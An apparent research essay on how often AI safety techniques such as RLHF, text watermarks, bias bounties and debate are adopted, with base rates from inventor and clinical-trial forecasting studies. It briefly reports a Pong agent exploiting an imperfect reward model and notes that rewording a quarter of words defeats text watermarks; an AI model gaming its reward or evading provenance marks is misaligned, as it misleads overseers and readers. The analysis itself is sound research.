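If the reward model gives two clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). For example, scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

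A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues said little about who would use their method. They called their work "a step towards practical applications" and wrote that "in the long run it would be desirable" for learning from preferences to be as easy as learning from a programmed score. A search for predictions of adoption would miss the paper because that statement only expresses a wish. The $36 cost of human feedback was a better clue to adoption, because cost had been the main practical objection to using such feedback.

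Christiano planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models, where people compare two answers instead of two clips, in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI's team completed its first in 2019. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. Anthropic, Google and Meta also trained their chat models with RLHF or close variants, so the technique had reached level 2 by 2023.

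Companies adopted RLHF largely for commercial reasons. A language model without such training just continues a text, and may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF made models answer questions, which customers would pay for. It's hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, since OpenAI also trained the model on examples of good answers and put it on a free public website.

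Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF counts as a safety technique. Those who say it does point out that its inventors were responding to the safety concern that a system might pursue a badly written goal. More ambitious methods of supervising AI also need many of the same parts, and researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails once somebody has built it.

Critics reply that RLHF made chatbots profitable and so helped start a race between companies. They also argue that it teaches models to give answers that people like, which can hide faults. The 2017 experiments included an early example of an imperfect reward model. In one test, a program instead of human judges compared the clips, using the game's real score. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, a system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points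 but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Supporters often answer the charge about the race by saying that companies would have developed RLHF anyway. This is plausible, but it reduces the credit as well as the blame. If so, a funder who supported the work in 2017 would mostly have helped it start earlier.

RLHF belongs in a count of techniques that spread, but with a note that product teams had their own reasons to want it. Its adoption is therefore a poor guide to whether a technique that only prevents rare disasters will spread.

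### Watermarks in AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text later. Watermarks offer most customers very little. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a formula uses the preceding text to sort the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model then favours green words. A detector that knows the formula counts the green words to recognise the text.

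If half of all words are green at each step and each list depends only on the word before, an unmarked 200-word text will contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, and would occur by chance in less than one in 10,000 unmarked texts.

If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, the pattern survives only where a word and the one before it are both unchanged, which is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56% of the text. The excess of 30 green words shrinks to about 17 on average, or 2.4 standard deviations. A detector that may wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked texts needs about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance variation would make it miss many texts like this one.

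Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that watermarks could reduce harm from language models, but they were judging the technique's usefulness, not predicting its adoption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a related method in 2022 while working at OpenAI. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes a hope from that time that the method could be "rolled out with future GPT releases".

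OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explained why the company had built a text watermark but not released it. The method was highly accurate, but people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It might also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written essays would produce 100,000 false accusations if it checked ten million of them.

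Google, by contrast, built its own watermark, SynthID, into Gemini and released the text version as open source. Google DeepMind had first watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This shows that watermarks need not make answers worse, but it doesn't address the worry that customers who want to hide their use of AI will switch to a rival. By 2024, text watermarks were at level 1. Two companies with similar technology had made opposite decisions, so tests of how well watermarks work would not have been enough to predict both decisions.

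Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that a machine can recognise them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The deadline for older systems is 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps.

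Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company is adding watermarks to comply with the Act. Anthropic uses a version of Google's method, and it marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to Europe. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. For six older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

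OpenAI moved to text watermarks later. In August 2026, its watermarks still mainly covered images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark in response to the Act. OpenAI planned to add it within weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Business customers using its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

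The new watermark still has much the same weakness that OpenAI described in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that, with a target false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages roughly 150 words long and 95% of those roughly 300 words long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words was enough to cut detection to 17%. Scientists had not removed the main technical objection, but the threat of a fine made it less important.

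Text watermarks are therefore at level 3 in the EU. Their depth of use is limited, because a teacher with a suspicious essay usually can't check it for a watermark. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic restricts its own to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. The companies have a reasonable motive, since a public detector would lead to false accusations, but most readers get no direct benefit from the watermarks.

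Aaronson's hope would have been scored as a wrong forecast in 2025, but by the end of 2026 it looks partly right, for a reason that had little to do with the quality of the watermark.

### Proposals that hardly anyone used

Failures are harder to find because companies seldom announce that they are not using something. One possible example is bias bounties, which pay outsiders to show that a system treats some groups of people unfairly. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues urged developers to try them and also recommended red teaming. Twitter ran a bias bounty for its photo-cropping program in 2021, then dismissed most of the team that ran it in late 2022. A few other organisations have held contests since, but no leading developer appears to run a permanent public bounty for bias in its main models.

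Brundage and colleagues recommended bounties for safety problems alongside bias bounties, and the safety bounties have been adopted more. Anthropic, for example, pays people who find ways around its classifiers. The recommendation was therefore a partial success if "bias and safety bounties" are one technique, and one success and one failure if they are two. A company might also run a private bias bounty by invitation, so a search can establish only that there is no public sign of one.

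Debate is another candidate. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. They hoped this would let people supervise AI on questions too hard to judge alone. A related proposal, iterated amplification, breaks a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer with help from AI. Researchers still study both ideas, but neither has become a standard way to train commercial models, and both remain at or near level 0. One researcher had expected methods like these to start working in fairly small models, and later estimated having been wrong about the size by a factor of about 100.

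Christiano worked on RLHF, debate and iterated amplification at OpenAI within a few years, and only RLHF was widely adopted. Someone who remembers only RLHF would overestimate how well the group predicted adoption, because they would leave out the two techniques that didn't catch on.

### How far memory distorts the rate

Suppose advocates predicted that 40 techniques would spread, and 10 did. Years later, people remember the predictions for 8 of those 10 but for only 6 of the other 30.

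| | Techniques | Predictions that people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 10 | 8 |
| Did not spread | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 14 |
| Share that spread | 25% | 57% |

The distortion depends on how much more likely people are to remember a success than a failure. Here the chances are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4. The true odds of success are 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. Multiplying by 4 gives the odds among remembered cases, 4 to 3, which is a success rate of about 57%. A larger search doesn't help if it finds cases in the same way. A funder who collected 140 cases like these would still estimate about 57%, but with more confidence.

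Critics can make the opposite error. Suppose a sceptic writes a history of hype in the field and finds 18 of the 30 failures but only 3 of the 10 successes. The success rate in that history is 3 in 21, or 14%, even if every case is reported accurately.

In formal verification, critics kept the Euclid designers' forecast from being forgotten by mocking it, and supporters now reply by quoting a bold forecast that those critics made.

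A funder who collects only predictions will also miss techniques that had none, such as RLHF. Suppose there were 10 such techniques in addition to the 40 with predictions, and 5 of them spread. The forecasting record would stay the same, with 10 of 40 predictions having come true. But the share of all techniques that spread would rise from 25% to 30% (15 of 50), and techniques without a prediction would have spread at twice the rate of those with one.

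### Sampling from an old agenda

A better method is to choose an old research agenda and score every technique in it, including those that have since been forgotten. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues would work well because it covers ten areas: red teaming, bounties, interpretability, outside audits, sharing information about incidents, audit trails, methods for protecting private data, secure hardware, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding for academic researchers' computing. Someone searching only for successes and failures would probably count red teaming and audits as successes and bias bounties as a failure, and leave out the rest.

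The scorer should choose the agenda without looking at how its proposals turned out. This is hard because the best-known old agendas may be famous because some of their ideas or authors succeeded. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is an obvious choice today partly because two of its authors went on to found Anthropic. It still contains many ideas that few people remember, such as capping the reward that a system can earn. Choosing at random from all the agendas published in a given year would be safer.

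One person should then write the list of techniques, splitting combined proposals such as "bias and safety bounties" before anyone looks up the results. Another should spend the same amount of time on each technique and record its level of uptake as of a fixed date, such as ten years after publication. Leaving out unclear cases would bring back the selection effect, because failed techniques leave less evidence. If 6 of 30 techniques reached level 2, 20 did not and 4 are unclear, the share that reached level 2 is between 20% (6 of 30) and 33% (10 of 30).

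An agenda can't include techniques that nobody had thought of yet, so an adoption rate based on agendas applies only to ideas that were developed enough to list. Most agendas also make recommendations rather than forecasts, so they can be used to measure how often techniques spread but not how often predictions come true.

A foundation's files would be a better source of predictions. Applicants often say what will become of their technique, and the foundation has these claims from both the applicants it rejected and those it funded. It could score all the applications from one year without relying on anyone's memory. It would still have to allow for the effect of its funding, since a rejected technique may have failed only because nobody paid for the work.

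## How well inventors and investigators forecast in other fields

AI safety has very few forecasts with known results, because no foundation seems to have published scores for its old applications. Other fields have thousands of such forecasts, and the closest parallels come from people with a stake in the outcome, such as inventors with a product to sell and doctors who run their own clinical trials.

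### Inventors who paid for a second opinion

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, evaluated more than 13,000 ideas for new products between 1976 and 2000. Inventors paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and had typically already spent several thousand dollars on their idea. An analyst, usually an engineer, rated each idea on 37 criteria, such as development risk and likely profit, and agreed on an overall grade with colleagues.

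In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions and found that 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money. Six returned more than 1,400%, which helped bring the average return across all 1,091 to 11.4%.

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared the analysts' grades with what happened to 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993. They counted an idea as a success if it ever earned sales revenue, and 60 (11%) did.

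| Grade | Advice to the inventor | Ideas | Share that sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% |
| B | Perhaps go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% |
| D | Doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 4% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% |

The analysts were good at ranking ideas, but 103 of the 148 that they graded C or better never sold. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the analysts neglected the base rate, comparing each idea with a few similar ones from their files without asking what share of all ideas succeeded. The analysts would have struggled to work out that share, because they learned about outcomes mainly from newspaper cuttings, and newspapers seldom report that a product failed to appear.

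The size of this error depends on how one interprets the grades, because the analysts gave no probabilities and may well have expected an idea they graded C to fail. The A grade also looks less impressive in a later sample of 465 ideas, where the analysts gave it only twice and neither idea sold.

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors who were advised to stop kept spending money on their inventions, and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop* (Adomdza, 2004) found that the more time inventors had put into an invention, the more they discounted the experts' advice. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reported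 that later data on these inventors showed little or no value from the extra effort.

Persistence is only indirect evidence of a bad forecast. An inventor may accept that a device has a 4% chance of selling and still enjoy building it. Åstebro and colleagues reviewed three explanations for why people start and continue unprofitable businesses (a taste for risk, overconfidence and rewards other than money) and found that none could account for all the evidence. To measure overconfidence directly, researchers have to ask people to estimate their probability of success.

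### Doctors who predicted their own trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each respondent gave the probability that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit, recruit as many patients as planned and finish by the planned date.

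The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An investigator who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

| Event | Trials with known outcomes | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
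|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, but much more so about the schedule than about the science. They could also tell, to some extent, which treatments would work. In a pair of trials where one found a benefit and the other did not, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. For finishing on time, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance.

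Of the three, recruitment is the most like adoption, because it depends on other people agreeing to take part. In interviews for *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, one investigator explained how a family doctor might overestimate it. A doctor with an interest in back pain sees three such patients a week, multiplies by five to account for the other doctors in the practice, and expects 15. But the true figure is about half that, because patients with back pain choose the doctor who is interested in it and the others see only one each. An AI researcher who gets many emails from engineers asking to try a new tool could overestimate its adoption in the same way.

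The study has some weaknesses. Only one investigator in six replied, nobody paid them to be accurate, and nearly all the answers were multiples of five, which suggests that many investigators didn't think very hard. A trial that finished one day late counted as a failure. Benjamin and colleagues also calculated that 27.3% of a much larger group of completed trials had finished on time, about twice the share in their sample. That figure is probably too high, because it leaves out trials still running after their deadline, but even so, it is 45 percentage points below the average forecast.

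### Experts with nothing to sell

People can also be too optimistic about work that is not their own. Experts' judgments of other people's ideas help show how much over-optimism comes from ownership.

In DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers tried 18 ways of motivating them, such as paying a bonus for every 100 points or telling them how others had done. They showed academic experts the results for three of these and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The experts had not designed the experiment, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people judge their own inventions.

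The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts also improved accuracy a lot. More eminent experts were not more accurate, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. DellaVigna and Pope also found that experts who had done research on a particular kind of motivation predicted its effect about as accurately as the other experts did. This is weak evidence that familiarity with an idea does not by itself distort judgement, though none of these experts stood to gain from the answer.

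Undergraduates, business students and online workers predicted the size of the effects less accurately than the experts did, but ranked the effects just as well. The online workers' combined ranking was better than the experts'. A funder usually needs a ranking, but also needs to know whether the best option has a 70% or a 20% chance of success.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still informative. Forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists overestimate how well their own field's interventions work.

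Some optimism about a technique is shared across a field rather than limited to the inventor. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which neurologists helping to run a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent neurologists. If the same is true in AI safety, a funder who asks another safety researcher about an applicant's technique would remove less of the bias than they might hope.

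### Measured delays

An inventor can correctly predict that a technique will spread but misjudge how long it will take. In *Software Technology Maturation*, Redwine and Riddle (1985) studied how long software technologies took to mature. Their cases included the Unix operating system, structured programming (a disciplined way of organising code) and formal verification. Pfleeger (1998) quotes their estimate of "15 to 20 years" before a technology is ready for popularisation. The slowest case took 23 years from the formulation of the idea.

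These years cover only the time until a technology is ready to spread, including basic research, working out the concept, developing it, and trying it out first within the original group and then outside it. Reaching level 2 or 3 would take longer. If the count starts from Hoare's 1969 paper, formal verification would have been ready to spread between 1984 and 1989, well before Hoare expected industry to use it widely. The list of cases, which includes Unix, also leans towards successes, and techniques that never mature have no delay to measure.

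In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three sources had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things:

- Balas and Bohen went from original research to use in practice by adding up estimates for separate stages. One of those stages had a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for this makes the total 17 to 23 years.
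- Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of research papers. This took 13 to 21 years, with an average of 17, but it measured how research builds on research and not when hospitals changed what they did.
- Wratschko went from the discovery of a drug to its sale. In the review's summary, 17 years is the top of the range and the average is 12.

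The agreement among the three is therefore mostly a coincidence. Only one of the estimates that Morris and colleagues found measured the delay up to use in practice, probably because publication dates are much easier to find. Their examples also suggest that the delay may have little to do with evidence. Experts took six years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after a review of the evidence supported them. Doctors also widely used another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

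The value of research depends considerably on how long its benefits are delayed. One estimate for British research on heart disease put the yearly return from better health at 9%, assuming a delay of 17 years. The return would be 13% with a delay of 10 years and 6% with a delay of 25 years.

### Why forecasts run high

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people usually forecast from an inside view, imagining each step of their plan and adding up the time. An outside view starts with what happened to similar projects. Kahneman once belonged to a group that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. One member, an expert on curricula, had made a similar estimate. When someone asked about comparable groups, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

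This habit leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. If it is the main cause of inventors' optimism, they believe their forecasts and would give much the same ones in private. Their errors should be largest for schedules, because plans seldom allow for delays. Showing inventors how similar projects turned out should make their forecasts more accurate.

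A less charitable explanation is that inventors exaggerate to get money, as Hoare suggested in 1996 about computer scientists. If so, their forecasts should be higher in grant applications than the ones they make privately, and the difference should shrink once they have the money or if someone pays them for accuracy.

The evidence suggests that some overoptimistic forecasts are sincere and some are not. The Canadian inventors who carried on were spending their own money, so they had no funder to mislead. The investigators in Benjamin and colleagues' study were answering a research survey, not reporting to a funder, and they were still far too optimistic about their schedules, as the planning fallacy predicts. Yet about 6% gave their trial no more than a 10% chance of recruiting the number of patients they had publicly registered as the target, so they had announced a target they did not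 expect to meet. Some of the others may have felt that a lead investigator ought to sound confident even in a survey.

Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, think a promise is more than a guess about the future, because it can attract the money, staff and partners needed to fulfil it. Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of components on a chip is the usual example. Chipmakers came to use it as a timetable, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up. On this account, a boldly promoted technique should spread further than an equally good one that is promoted less. This effect should depend on other people taking up the promise, and most of the Canadian inventors had nobody else to recruit.

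Correcting for the planning fallacy is difficult when the people making the correction also affect the outcome. Suppose a technique will become standard only if three funders support it, and all three decline because they think forecasts of adoption usually fail. The technique disappears, adding one more failed forecast to the record. The funders may have been right to decline, but the failure doesn't prove it, because their decision helped cause it.

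The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern in a 1990 book on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the systems had doubts about their accuracy because they knew how the tests and calculations had been done. Officials committed to the missiles but not involved in building them were much more certain. Opponents of the programme were the least certain. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

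Kahneman and Lovallo expect closeness to a project to cause overconfidence, while MacKenzie found that closeness revealed the flaws. These views are partly compatible because they concern different questions. An engineer may know exactly why a system is inaccurate today and still expect to fix it by next spring. But for a funder deciding whom to distrust, the planning fallacy is a reason to doubt the inventor, while the certainty trough is a reason to worry more about the enthusiastic manager or policy adviser who has read the inventor's paper.

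The trough also fits with exaggeration for money, since an engineer with private doubts can still write a confident application. The interviews on recruitment are harder to interpret. All the interviewees thought investigators were generally too optimistic, but several said they tried to be as pessimistic as possible about their own studies. These investigators may have learned from experience, as MacKenzie's engineers had, or believed they were exceptions.

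### How well this applies to AI safety

None of these studies scored forecasts of routine use by other organisations, which is what an advocate of a safety technique usually predicts. A Canadian invention counted as a success after a single sale, which is closer to level 1 than to level 2. The trial investigators were predicting their own results and schedules. An advocate must predict both that the work will succeed and that other organisations will want it, so there is no obvious reason to expect advocates to be more accurate. However, the 7% to 9% of inventions that reached the market is not a suitable base rate for safety techniques.

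Many safety researchers work for the companies that might use their techniques. *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* reports that 6.5% of independent inventors' products reached the market, and that the chance was four to eight times higher for inventions developed by established firms. This implies 26% to 52% for the firms, though they may have dropped many weak ideas before anyone counted them. A researcher at Anthropic can talk to the staff who test its models before release, while an independent inventor in Ontario had no such access to a manufacturer. Employment should improve both the chance of reaching level 1 and the accuracy of forecasts about it. It helps much less with level 2, because the same researcher may know almost nothing about Google's plans.

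It also blurs the certainty trough. At an AI company, the people who built a monitoring tool may work near those who rely on it, so users can learn of the builders' doubts sooner than generals learned of missile engineers' doubts. Advisers and legislators who want to require the tool are still far from the people who built it, and they are the ones who can take it to level 3.

The small number of adopters also makes forecasting harder. Individual quirks tend to cancel out when thousands of customers decide separately, but if only five companies matter, one executive's departure or one embarrassing incident can change the result, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team and with its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. A base rate from consumer products doesn't account for this. But a funder can ask all five companies whether they would use a technique, while nobody could ask every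 potential buyer of a consumer product.

Delays in AI safety already look shorter than 15 to 20 years. RLHF went from a paper in 2017 to level 2 in 2023, and text watermarks went from Aaronson's proposal in 2022 to a legal requirement in the EU in 2026. Both are successes chosen with hindsight, and both drew on older research, so counting from the best-known proposal makes the delays look shorter than they were. Still, delays may be shorter in AI because software companies can change their products in weeks and AI now does much of the programming.

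Long delays in other fields have sometimes become much shorter too. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Researchers could build on decades of earlier work, governments paid for factories before they knew which vaccines would succeed, and regulators gave the trials priority. Money and urgency shortened the stages that people controlled. AI may also shorten the time needed to write code, run experiments and find proofs, but it does not necessarily make a company want the result.

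Faster progress can also make a technique obsolete before it spreads. Seventeen months after Anthropic announced promising results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's researchers reported giving the technique lower priority.

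## Using the record to plan a research portfolio

A funder dividing money and people among several lines of research first has to separate advocates' predictions of uptake from the rest of what they have written. The table lists 30 statements about safety techniques, grouped by kind, with levels as of December 2026.

| Technique and source | Date | Kind of statement | Deadline | Level reached | Depth |
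|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification, Hoare | 1969 | Forecast of uptake | None | 3 in railways, 2 in chip design, 0 or 1 for most software | Full proofs of critical parts |
| Verified Euclid programs, Euclid's designers | 1970s | Forecast of uptake | None | 0 | None |
| Ideas from verification, Hoare and colleagues | 2007 | Forecast of uptake | 2022 | 2 | Mostly finding errors |
| Interpretability scans, Amodei | 2025 | Forecast of uptake | None | 1 | Partial |
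| Formal verification, Kleppmann | 2025 | Forecast of uptake | None | 1 or 2 in critical components | Full proofs of small components |
| Formal verification, De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | Forecast of failure | None | Wrong for some critical software, right so far for most business software | Full proofs in the exceptions |
| Sparse autoencoders, Smith and colleagues | 2025 | Forecast of limited impact | None | Right so far | One tool among several |
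| Standardised model cards, Mitchell and colleagues | 2018 | Other forecast | "Near term" | Right; not about level | Does not apply |
| Datasheets and workflow, Gebru and colleagues | 2020 | Other forecast | None | Right so far; not about level | Does not apply |
| Secrecy in red teaming, Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | Other forecast | None | Unclear; not about level | Does not apply |
| Automated red teaming, Perez and colleagues | 2022 | Judgement of usefulness | None | At least 1 | Alongside human testers |
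| Sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's team | 2023 | Judgement of feasibility | None | Looks too optimistic | Useful for exploration |
| Provably safe AI, Tegmark and Omohundro | 2023 | Forecast of feasibility | None | 0 for general-purpose AI | None |
| "MRI for AI", Amodei | 2025 | Forecast of feasibility | 2030 to 2035 | 0 so far | None |
| Linear probes, Smith and colleagues | 2025 | Forecast of feasibility | None | 2 | Largely as described |
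| Comparing models by their cards, Mitchell and colleagues | 2018 | Conditional | None | Condition met for popular models | Comparison still difficult |
| Verifying compiler, Hoare | 2003 | Conditional | Ten years or more | 2 for simple checks | Shallow |
| Reverse-engineering models, Elhage and colleagues | 2021 | Conditional | None | 0 | None |
| A million lines of verified code, Hoare and Misra | 2005 | Goal | 2025 | No level applies | Depends on which proofs count |
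| RLHF, Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Hope | None | 2 | As described, mostly for commercial reasons |
| Text watermarks, Aaronson | 2022 | Hope | None | 3 in the EU | Limited, as few people can check for them |
| Red-teaming standards, Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | Goal | None | Not met | Partial |
| Superalignment, OpenAI | 2023 | Goal | July 2027 | Not met so far | Team closed in 2024 |
| Detecting most model problems, Amodei | 2025 | Goal | 2027 | Not met so far | Finds some problems |
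| Datasheets, Gebru and colleagues | 2018 | Recommendation | None | About 2 | Often complete for popular datasets only |
| Data statements, Bender and Friedman | 2018 | Recommendation | None | Unclear | Unknown |
| Model cards, Mitchell and colleagues | 2018 | Recommendation | None | 3 for the most capable models, 2 for other popular ones | Mostly shallow |
| Red teaming, Brundage and colleagues | 2020 | Recommendation | None | 3 in the EU for the most capable models, about 2 elsewhere | Under an hour per tester to several months |
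| Sharing red-teaming methods, Brundage and colleagues | 2020 | Recommendation | None | 1 or 2 | Partial |
| Guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues | 2024 | Proposal | None | 0 for general-purpose AI | None |

Only five of the 30 statements are forecasts by advocates that people would use a technique. Fifteen are recommendations, proposals, goals, hopes or conditionals. Five are about whether a technique would work, two are predictions of failure or limited impact, and three are forecasts about something else.

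Four of the five adoption forecasts concern formal verification, and only the 2007 forecast has a deadline. None of the five covers red teaming, model cards or RLHF, all of which spread widely.

### Two successes in five

Suppose a forecast counts as a success if the technique has reached level 2 in at least one field. Hoare's 1969 forecast then succeeds because of chips and railways, though this reading is generous because he was writing about programs in general. The 2007 forecast also succeeds, and the Euclid designers' forecast fails. The two 2025 forecasts fail for now, because interpretability is only at level 1 and the proofs of small components are not the mainstream use Kleppmann predicted.

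Two in five is 40%, but the true success rate could be very different. If we start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the true rate follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution with mean (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). With two successes and three failures, the mean is 3/7, or about 43%, and 90% of the Beta(3, 4) distribution lies between about 15% and 73%.

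The result also depends heavily on what counts as success.

| What counts as success | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher in at least one field | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42% to 94% |
| Level 2 or higher in at least one field | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15% to 73% |
| The same, leaving out the 2025 forecasts | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Level 3 in at least one field | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6% to 58% |
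| Level 3 in every field the forecast covered | 0 of 5 | 14% | 1% to 39% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes the five forecasts are independent and typical. Hoare wrote or co-wrote two of them, and the forecasts are on the list because people still remember them. A funder would need about 65 independent forecasts to narrow the interval to 43% plus or minus ten percentage points.

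### How much a forecast adds

To judge how much to rely on an advocate's forecast, a funder needs to know how much more often advocates make such forecasts about techniques that later spread than about techniques that don't. The success rate of promoted techniques is not enough, even if it is known precisely. If 43% of promoted techniques spread, but so do 43% of similar techniques that nobody promoted, then promotion doesn't help the funder predict which techniques will spread.

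The rule for updating on a claim uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim given uptake) / P(claim given no uptake)

Suppose a funder gives a technique a 15% chance of reaching level 2 before hearing from its advocate, which is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. Suppose also that advocates predict success for 78% of the techniques that spread and 60% of those that don't, a ratio of 1.3. If the advocate predicts success, the odds rise to about 0.229, which is a probability of 19%.

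Of 1,000 such techniques, 150 spread, and 117 of those had a confident advocate. Of the 850 that didn't spread, 510 also had a confident advocate. So 627 techniques had a confident advocate, and 117 of them spread, which is the same 19%.

If every advocate predicts success, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 15%. The ratio could be below 1 if the techniques most likely to spread are those, like RLHF, that nobody had to promote.

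A more specific claim can be much stronger evidence. Suppose two large developers had already agreed to try 40% of the techniques that later spread, but only 5% of the others, when the inventor applied for funding. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and learning of such an agreement raises the chance of adoption from 15% to 59%.

Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for safety techniques, but old industrial data show that forecasts can be right on average and still be nearly useless for choosing projects. *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) describes a drug laboratory whose staff estimated the chance of technical completion for 79 projects. Their average estimate was 81%, and the laboratory completed 76% of the projects. But using the estimates to predict which projects would be completed would have given the wrong answer about 30% of the time, compared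 with 36% by chance.

Forecasts may be more useful when the forecaster's own organisation will be the user. Mansfield also reports that one large company's first forecasts explained about 87% of the variation in profits from its new processes but only 14% for its new products. A company can decide to use its own process, but it has to persuade other people to buy a product. The same distinction probably applies to level 1 and level 2.

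### Three invented projects

Adoption is only one part of a funding decision. A simple formula is:

value of a grant = chance that the technique works × chance that people use it in time if it works × benefit if they do × share of that benefit due to the grant

Companies have long used similar calculations. IRI's *TVP*, a guide to measuring industrial research, multiplies the chance of technical success by the chance of commercial success. According to Mansfield, General Electric rated projects partly on how easily they would move into operations.

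The three projects below cost the same, and their benefits are in arbitrary units. The applicants and a group of outsiders disagree only about adoption.

| | Proofs for AI-written code | Cheaper activation probes | A test for hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Benefit if people use it | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Share due to the grant | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of use, applicant's estimate | 80% | 80% | 70% |
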